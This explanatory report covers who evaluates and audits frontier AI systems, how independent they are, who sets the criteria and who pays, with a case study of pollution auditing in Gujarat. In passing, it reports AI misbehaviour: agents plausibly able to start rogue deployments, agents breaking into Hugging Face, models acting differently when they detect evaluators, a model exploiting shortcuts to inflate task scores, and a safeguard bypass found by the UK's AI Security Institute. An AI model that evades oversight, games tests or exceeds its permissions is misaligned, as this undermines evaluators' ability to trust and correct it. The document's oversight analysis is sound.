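# Independence and Legitimacy of Evaluators and Auditors of AI Systems

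## What AI evaluators do and what makes them independent

AI evaluators are the people and organisations that test AI systems, or check what developers say about them, so that others can decide whether to release, buy, insure or regulate those systems. Some work inside the company that built the system, while others work for non-profits, private firms, governments, universities or certification bodies. The public relies on their findings because it can check little for itself. The most capable general-purpose systems, or "frontier" AI, mostly run on their developers' own computers, and much of the information relevant to their safety is confidential.

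Demand for outside evaluators of AI systems rose sharply in 2026. In July, Illinois enacted a law that will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access the companies' own employees have. That same month, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

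### Evaluations, audits and third parties

An evaluation uses one or more tests to measure what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. For example, measuring how often a model gives useful help with a cyberattack is an evaluation. An audit would also require someone to compare that rate with a limit set beforehand, confirm that the tested model is the one customers get, and sign a conclusion.

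People in the field blur the distinction between evaluation and auditing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, published a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, saying it had never meant to claim it had audited anything. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first frontier AI audits. It places the review at the lowest of its four levels of assurance, where the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Three of the paper's authors work at METR.

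Checking also differs by who does it. In first-party checking, developers test their own systems. In second-party checking, a customer tests a product before relying on it. A third party is neither developer nor customer. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gives the usual reasons for wanting one: fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise.

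The term "third party" describes an evaluator's position but does not guarantee its independence. Developers sometimes hire third parties just for extra capacity. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, calls this "supplementation". The outsiders build specialised tests or help during busy periods, and their main purpose is not to check the developer's safety claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, each acting as a third party even though they are direct competitors.

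### One evaluation in six steps

An evaluation that matters has six steps. Someone sets the criteria, someone chooses and pays an evaluator, the developer grants access, the evaluator runs the tests, the evaluator reports the results, and someone acts on them. A pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 is a good example because METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes unusually openly where the companies were involved.

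METR set the criteria by asking whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided this question into means, motive and opportunity. Whoever chooses the question can bias the conclusions without falsifying any results. Had METR asked only about the models on public sale, it would have missed the companies' internal models. In other evaluations, the criteria come from the developer's own safety policy, and Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use instead.

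Each company agreed to take part in METR's work without a regulator assigning METR to it, and METR took no fee. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an outside evaluation usually happens because a developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and either way the developer controls the terms. A developer can pick an evaluator it expects to be lenient, and an evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants another contract or invitation.

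The companies then gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought" (the text a model writes as it works through a problem), and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. By contrast, most evaluators can only send a system inputs and read its outputs, usually for no more than a few weeks and often for only days, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers hold nearly all the power in these arrangements. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups could not query the model involved.

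Test results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill and effort, because a weak attempt to elicit a dangerous ability can make an unsafe model look safe. Developers can also hinder testing by setting tight usage limits or changing the model partway through. The model's own behaviour can skew the results as well. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, found that frontier models tend to answer more cautiously when they appear to be talking to an AI company's employee. The effect was small on average, but the lab's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the shift harder to detect.

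METR made its largest concessions in reporting. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information could be published. METR then wrote a public report that they had no right to veto. Any company could withdraw silently before approving its material, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Although it stands by those conclusions, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

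The pilot's conclusions were that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The pilot did not require anyone to act on these conclusions. The last step is responding to the findings, and here a developer can shelve them, a regulator can ignore them, and a buyer can read more into a good result than the tests support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus on how to act on outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior employee accountable for the response and sending serious unresolved concerns to the board, and eventually to government. Some developers have acted voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by British and American government institutes that found problems, which developers then addressed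 before launch.

### Independence, competence and legitimacy

Independence is freedom from ties or pressures that could change what an evaluator tests, finds or reports. An evaluator is independent in fact if these do not affect its judgement, so that its report would have been the same without them. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider who knew of its visible ties, such as fees, shareholdings, past jobs and friendships, would conclude that its judgement was unaffected. Outsiders cannot inspect an evaluator's judgement directly, so they rely mostly on appearance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which proposes tests built on the judgement of outside professionals, therefore calls for "visible" independence.

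An evaluator can appear more or less independent than it is. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with them shaped the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls. An engineer who owns shares in a developer may report its failings candidly, but a sceptical reader would still be right to discount the report, because the reader cannot check whether the engineer was candid.

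Ties other than money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one whose evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. It also requires that the evaluator be able to run and repeat the tests, and that the evaluator's institution last long enough to keep doing so.

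Among twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed their tests without controlling the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The study's leading example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute. In a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, its researchers built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The Kenyan institute had a government mandate and evident skill, but others controlled the infrastructure.

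Independence is separate from competence, the skill to do the work well, and from legitimacy, the accepted right to set criteria or pass judgement. A developer's safety team may understand a model better than anyone else and still lack independence. A regulator may have the right to demand a test without knowing how to design one, a gap that *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes as common. METR has competence and a fair degree of independence, but no legislature gave it the authority to decide how much risk from rogue agents the public should accept. Kalkar and colleagues would not leave that decision to evaluators. They would have lawmakers decide which systems need outside checks and evaluators apply the criteria.

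### The main kinds of evaluator

Company safety teams do first-party checking, which means they are paid by the developer whose systems they test. Microsoft's AI red team, for instance, attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses before others do. Such teams have the best access to the systems but also the most obvious conflict of interest. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, an outside evaluation group, so she had a stake in outside evaluation.

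METR, a non-profit, gets most of its funding from donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept extensive free use of those companies' models, and it earns a little from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

Specialist firms sell evaluation as a service. Apollo Research (2026), known for testing whether models deceive, became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in January 2026. It raised money from investors and is building products to monitor AI agents, while philanthropy still supports its governance and part of its research. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the company asks clients for market rates, refuses pay that depends on results, and removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from work on that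 developer.

Government institutes run on public money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute), has much less.

Academic and benchmark groups publish standard sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models. Epoch AI, one of the best known, is a non-profit that depends on donors. Its *Funders* page lists gifts from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, totaling at least $34.6 million between March 2025 and October 2026.

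Certification bodies are usually private organisations that charge the companies they certify. They mostly examine how a company manages its AI rather than what a particular model can do. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management.

### A field of a few hundred people

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. They estimated 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which they still counted as a non-profit. The worldwide figure excludes conventional computer-security auditing, a mature business with a far larger workforce.

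Ordinary independence rules are hard to apply when the pool of experts is this small and evaluators and developers want to hire the same people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes with the labs for staff because it has to follow the frontier of safety research closely. Many of the experts own shares in frontier companies. Banning them all might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company under audit and everyone else discloses theirs. They would also let people who have just left a developer work on a narrow technical part of an audit, but not lead it.

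Clients are scarce as well. Other professions start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues name only seven companies when they compare developers' safety policies, so one firm would need all seven as clients.

Social ties between evaluators and AI companies may also weaken evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves work for evaluation bodies, warn of an ideological "monoculture", because evaluators and company staff often share friends, professional networks and assumptions about which risks matter. Putting evaluators inside the companies could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe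 for cultural capture".

Evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would hurt the organisation but not threaten its existence. The same loss probably would threaten the survival of an organisation whose main product is assessments based on confidential access.

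The number of potential evaluators depends on what counts as a qualification. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team must include every role on the development team, which favors people who have worked at the labs. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators who also understand the settings where people use AI, and would include interviewers, industry specialists and, for some tests, people with disabilities. This would add many candidates for evaluating a hiring tool or AI tutor, but far fewer for inspecting a developer's internal agents. For that work, Brundage and colleagues see more promise in retraining academics who already have many of the technical skills.

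## Who sets the criteria that AI systems are judged by

Setting criteria for an AI evaluation takes three decisions: what to measure, how to measure it, and what result counts as passing. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer might measure how much the model helps people with no laboratory training. It could test this with written questions about pathogens or with supervised laboratory work. It then has to decide how much help is too much.

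The choice of method is the most technical of these decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a biology test that may measure only general knowledge of microbes, in which case a high score reveals little about weapons. Specialists can debate such choices using evidence, but the choices still affect results substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK's AISI, in which performance rose by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) to 100 million. Performance was still rising at 100 million.

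OpenAI also cites METR's work on the model GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Under a hypothetical rule against releasing models with estimates above 8 hours, METR's decision on whether to count those successes would have determined whether GPT-5.4 could be released.

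Setting the pass mark for an AI system means judging how much risk is acceptable, which takes more than technical skill. Suppose every expert agreed that a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack killing 5,000 people. That averages half a death a year, fewer than many household products cause. Two people could accept these figures and still disagree about releasing the model, without either making a scientific mistake. One would release it because the average toll is low, while the other would hold it back because they think a company should not expose strangers to a massacre, however unlikely.

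Choosing what to measure involves the same kind of judgement, because testing for weapons but not job losses ranks one harm above another. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues for basing legal thresholds on cyber ability, because a model either exploits a real software vulnerability or it doesn't. According to the article, that would probably be disputed much less than a model's usefulness to bioweapon makers or its part in encouraging self-harm. This is a good reason to start with cyber ability, but a harm that is easy to measure may not matter most, and somebody still has to decide how many successful break-ins are too many.

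### Developers and their industry bodies

Developers currently make all three decisions for many important tests. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes among its member companies, internal teams check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as providing substantial help with weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may confirm the work, which can mean checking that the tests met the company's "internal requirements". They could correctly confirm that a model stayed below a threshold even if that threshold was far too high.

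The best case for letting developers set the criteria is that they know their systems, see new abilities first, and can rewrite a threshold much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a developer whose model is about to cross a threshold has a commercial reason to move the threshold. Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of a technology policy lab at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the companies are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". itbb's newsletter *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, which repeats her remark, also reports that companies scored an average of 52% on keeping earlier voluntary commitments. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

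A developer can shape the criteria even when a government does the testing. When AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided the malicious cyber requests. AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden answers to these requests, so OpenAI's choice of requests did not prevent an embarrassing result. But if AISI had found nothing, that result would have applied only to the kinds of request OpenAI had included.

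An industry body can at least stop each company from picking whichever method makes it look best. The Forum says that evaluators design their studies so differently that readers struggle to compare the results, and that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities do not yet exist. Its report describes what members do or are considering, without prescribing anything. It suggests lighter checks for models far from a critical threshold and heavier ones for models close to it, but members set their own thresholds. One would not expect a membership body to go much further, since its rules would bind the companies that run it.

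The OpenAI playbook, published in May 2026, comes from one company, but OpenAI hopes it will inform national and international standards. It is almost entirely about method. OpenAI wants evaluators to state whether they are testing what a model can do at its best, how well safeguards resist attack, or how models compare. It also wants them to report the "harness", the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps, and to check for distortions, such as a model that has already seen the answers or is deliberately underperforming.

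Much of this advice works against OpenAI's short-term interest, because stronger testing makes its models look more dangerous. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking tests with a harness that preserved relevant context over long tasks. An evaluator using a simpler harness would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

Other parts of the playbook suit OpenAI better. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through its own coding product, Codex, which is reasonable because customers are likely to use the models that way. But it also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' systems. A rival might fairly ask whether OpenAI's models have an advantage in software built by OpenAI. The playbook does allow a fixed set of several harnesses instead.

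OpenAI sets no pass level and does not cover how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave. In one of its examples, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by indicating that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. OpenAI rightly wants evaluators to publish such figures, but nobody has said how high the figure must be before the result no longer counts as evidence of good behavior.

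### Standards bodies and governments

Standards bodies have a better claim to neutrality than a single company, and a shared method lets buyers compare results. These bodies usually prefer specifying methods to setting pass levels. The best-known American example is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. This voluntary guide to finding and managing risks lets organisations choose how much risk to tolerate.

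The international network of government AI institutes could bring more countries into developing common methods. But Kenya's part in the 2025 joint exercise showed that membership does not give every country equal control over the measurements.

Legislatures and the regulators they appoint have the strongest claim to set the pass level, because voters can remove the people responsible and a law binds developers that disagree with it. Their weakness is a lack of technical knowledge, and handing the work to specialist agencies can take it out of public view. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, for example, that President Trump's order of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), two other agencies and White House officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide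 when a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the final determination belongs to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body such as NIST. Secrecy is sensible here because publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train for it, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is a good one. The threshold decides only which models fall under the order, so somebody would still have to set out what a covered model must do to pass.

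### Evaluators and the people who bear the risk

An evaluator that writes its own criteria can ask about things a developer would rather avoid. METR did this when it asked whether agents inside four companies could start running without permission. The Frontier Model Forum also sees value in outsiders choosing their own methods, because a safety claim is more believable if it holds up under a different kind of test. But METR asked about loss of control because it exists to study it. A group worried about discrimination would have asked the same companies different questions, and voters had no say in which questions were asked.

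People whom AI systems could harm have an obvious claim to a say in the criteria. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that the public would not trust a body that tested only for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public interest organisations and allied governments, and protect funding for assessments of rights such as privacy.

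Public consultation is the more common route. US agencies making rules normally have to publish a draft and take comments from anyone. Companies and campaign groups can pay staff to write comments, while most people never hear about the draft. The agency can also reject any comments it receives. Consultation is better at revealing harms that the experts overlooked than at settling how much risk is acceptable. People in other countries may face the same risk but have no vote.

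### The FRONTIER Act's pass standard

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now before the US Congress, would divide these decisions among several parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with bipartisan support. It grew out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to assess whether they control catastrophic risk well enough.

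"Well enough" means that a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, or evading its developer's control.

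The bill gives no formula for weighing benefits against risks. One natural approach is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. If a model has anticipated benefits of $20 billion a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the model passes easily. An IVO that put the chance at 3% would calculate an expected loss of $30 billion and fail the model. Another IVO might accept the 3% but expect $50 billion of benefits from faster medical research, and pass it. There is no track record of AI catastrophes that could settle the probability, and forecasts of benefits are hardly more reliable.

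This model would exceed a fixed ceiling, such as one chance in 10,000 per year, on either estimate of the risk. Under the bill's standard, however, a model with ten times the benefits may carry ten times the risk. The definition also doesn't address who gets the benefits and who bears the risk, so profits and cures in one place could offset danger to people elsewhere. It doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models don't already provide.

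There is still a serious case for the standard. A ban on any catastrophic risk might rule out every highly capable model. A fixed ceiling on risk ignores what society loses by going without a useful model, and if a model would speed up the search for medicines, delaying it would also lead to deaths. A test that counted only harms would also fit poorly with Obernolte's stated aim, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), for regulation to keep pace "without undermining American innovation".

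The table shows who would decide what. The Under Secretary is a new Commerce Department official for AI security.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Congress | Only catastrophic risks, as the bill defines them |
| Which developers need an IVO | Congress, at over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The Under Secretary may raise these figures |
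| Which capabilities trigger concern | Each developer, in its own safety framework | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks |
| How to measure whether safeguards are adequate | Each IVO, in a plan it proposes | The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate |
| Whether a developer meets the pass standard | The IVO | It must apply Congress's balance of benefits and risk |
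| Whether to suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | Only on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |

Congress would write the pass standard, but the IVO would decide most of what that standard requires. Two licensed IVOs could judge the same developer by different metrics and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would choose which one to hire. The Under Secretary could reduce these differences by setting detailed minimum requirements for assessments, and would have to seek public comment on those rules.

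The bill also requires a separate yearly audit for a larger group of developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would check whether a developer had substantially complied with its own framework, so a company with lenient thresholds could do well. Only the IVO would have to assess whether the framework was good enough, and smaller developers would not be subject to that assessment.

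If a model failed the pass standard, the IVO would recommend corrections, but the model would not automatically come off the market. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether that response was adequate. The fines in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day, are for breaches such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or withholding reports. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, a political appointee, would then make the final decision on whether the risk was acceptable or the model should be suspended.

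### When governments steer the criteria

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk framework. NIST has since posted a notice that it is revising the framework. Because the instruction concerned what to measure, a company following the revised framework could pass a review without anyone asking about those subjects.

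The administration's reason was free speech. It wanted AI systems built with free expression in mind and the government to buy AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas". This argument is serious for misinformation, because anyone who measures it must first decide what is true, and government guidance on it may influence what companies let people say. An elected government is also entitled to change what its own agencies study.

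Critics can reply that someone also has to decide what counts as neutral. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the plan's target as "perceived" ideological bias, which leaves open how much bias there was. Deleting the words also does not remove the harms. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, warned that organisations relying on the framework might have to supplement it if they still wanted to protect against risks in the deleted areas.

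The same plan tasked CAISI, a centre within NIST, with evaluating Chinese frontier models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party messaging, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan*. In an evaluation published that September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American comparison models.

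There are good grounds for the test, since people who use a model for news or homework cannot see which answers a foreign state has shaped, and buyers may reasonably want to know. The objection is that the test is selective. A US government agency designed it to measure Chinese propaganda, at the request of a White House that wanted American AI to win. Giving American models the same questions measures only how often they repeat Chinese narratives, not American ones.

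The two instructions are also in tension, since the White House told NIST to drop misinformation from its framework while asking NIST's own testing centre, CAISI, to measure one kind of misinformation. A defender could answer that both instructions address state control of speech, whether by American officials policing opinion or Chinese officials censoring it. But by that principle, CAISI should also test models for American government messaging.

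Setting priorities is a less visible way to steer evaluation. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes a general shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security, which included restructuring the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. A government can have good reasons for such a shift, but a federal test result from 2026 may measure something different from one issued in 2024.

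### Hassabis's standards body and the case for separation

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would also have federal oversight, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most of its money would probably come from industry, because it would need to pay for top talent and large amounts of computing.

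The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier", develop the tests and carry them out with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to update its evaluations, perhaps every quarter, and to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger justified it.

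Rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis' idea, according to Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency able to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a regulator similar to FINRA that July. A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

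Hassabis's plan is attractive because testers who discover that a benchmark has become too easy could replace it within months, without waiting for a legislature. But the companies being tested would largely fund the body that decides what passes, and at first they would help it develop the tests. Hassabis recognises part of this problem and wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests, so that developers cannot tailor models to them. That would not stop the funders from pressing for a lower pass mark.

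Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they rated. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues note a worry that public members can acquire conflicts of interest and drift from public priorities. They also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would readily accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

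The proposed alternative is to split the work among separately funded institutions. One, with no funding from AI companies, would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. RAND could work with the CDT, for example, to combine expertise in national security and civil rights. Government intelligence could help improve the tests, but officials would not write them.

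The main argument for having different bodies set the standard and test against it is that a body doing both can adjust either the standard or the test to get the result it wants. If several important models were about to fail, it could lower the standard and present the change as a technical update. Separation would also make mistakes easier to trace. After an accident, investigators could ask whether the standard was too weak or the testers had missed something, and different people would be responsible for each. The FRONTIER Act would only partly separate the two roles, since an IVO would use its own metrics to apply a standard written by Congress.

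Separate institutions for writing standards and running tests would compete to hire from the same small pool of experts. People who write standards without running tests may also ask for things that nobody can measure. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the science is immature, and propose that any new body state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. They also want it to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

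## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Developers usually choose the outside evaluators of their AI systems, and often pay them too. This arrangement, called "auditee pays", is also standard in financial auditing, and most American proposals for AI would keep it. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. They would typically do so too under a pilot that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026, which lets the state approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs).

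### Bias without a bribe

Suppose three honest evaluators disagree about how long to spend trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. One thinks two days is enough, another wants two weeks and the third wants a month. The developer hires the first, perhaps only because it is cheaper and the launch is close. That evaluator reports its findings accurately, but the published result comes from the weakest test. A developer that hired all three and published only the most favorable report would mislead readers even more.

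Evaluators with a reputation for leniency also attract more work, while an evaluator that delays a client's launch may not be hired by that client again. Many evaluators refuse fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct form of this incentive. But Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. This applies even to evaluators who charge nothing, since they need access to the next model.

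An AI evaluator that also sold safety advice to a developer would risk losing both incomes if it wrote a harsh report. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

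An evaluator can also lean towards its client without noticing. Evaluations involve many small judgement calls, such as whether an ambiguous answer counts as dangerous or whether a failed attack deserves another day's work. Someone who has spent weeks with a developer's staff, and hopes to be invited back, will tend to find their explanations reasonable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The paper's own experiment shows that changing who pays can still help a great deal, which suggests that this unconscious bias is not the whole problem.

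### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the experiment hired and paid private audit firms, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors probably never took them.

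The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
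- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this class themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the re-check readings.

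Under the old rules, about 56% of re-checked readings across all pollutants met the standard, but the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. They passed about 85 of every 100 readings, and if the re-checks were right, at least 29 of those passes, about a third, were false. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which brought false passes down to roughly one in twelve.

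Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some misreporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

The new rules led plants to pollute less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings that met the standard hardly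 changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the tests, and re-checks are a weak threat if lenient auditors keep getting hired. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect.

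### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI is that the same firm reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid it. Hiring reputable evaluators therefore does not resolve the conflict of interest. The experiment also suggests that recertification and rotation do little by themselves, since Gujarat had both.

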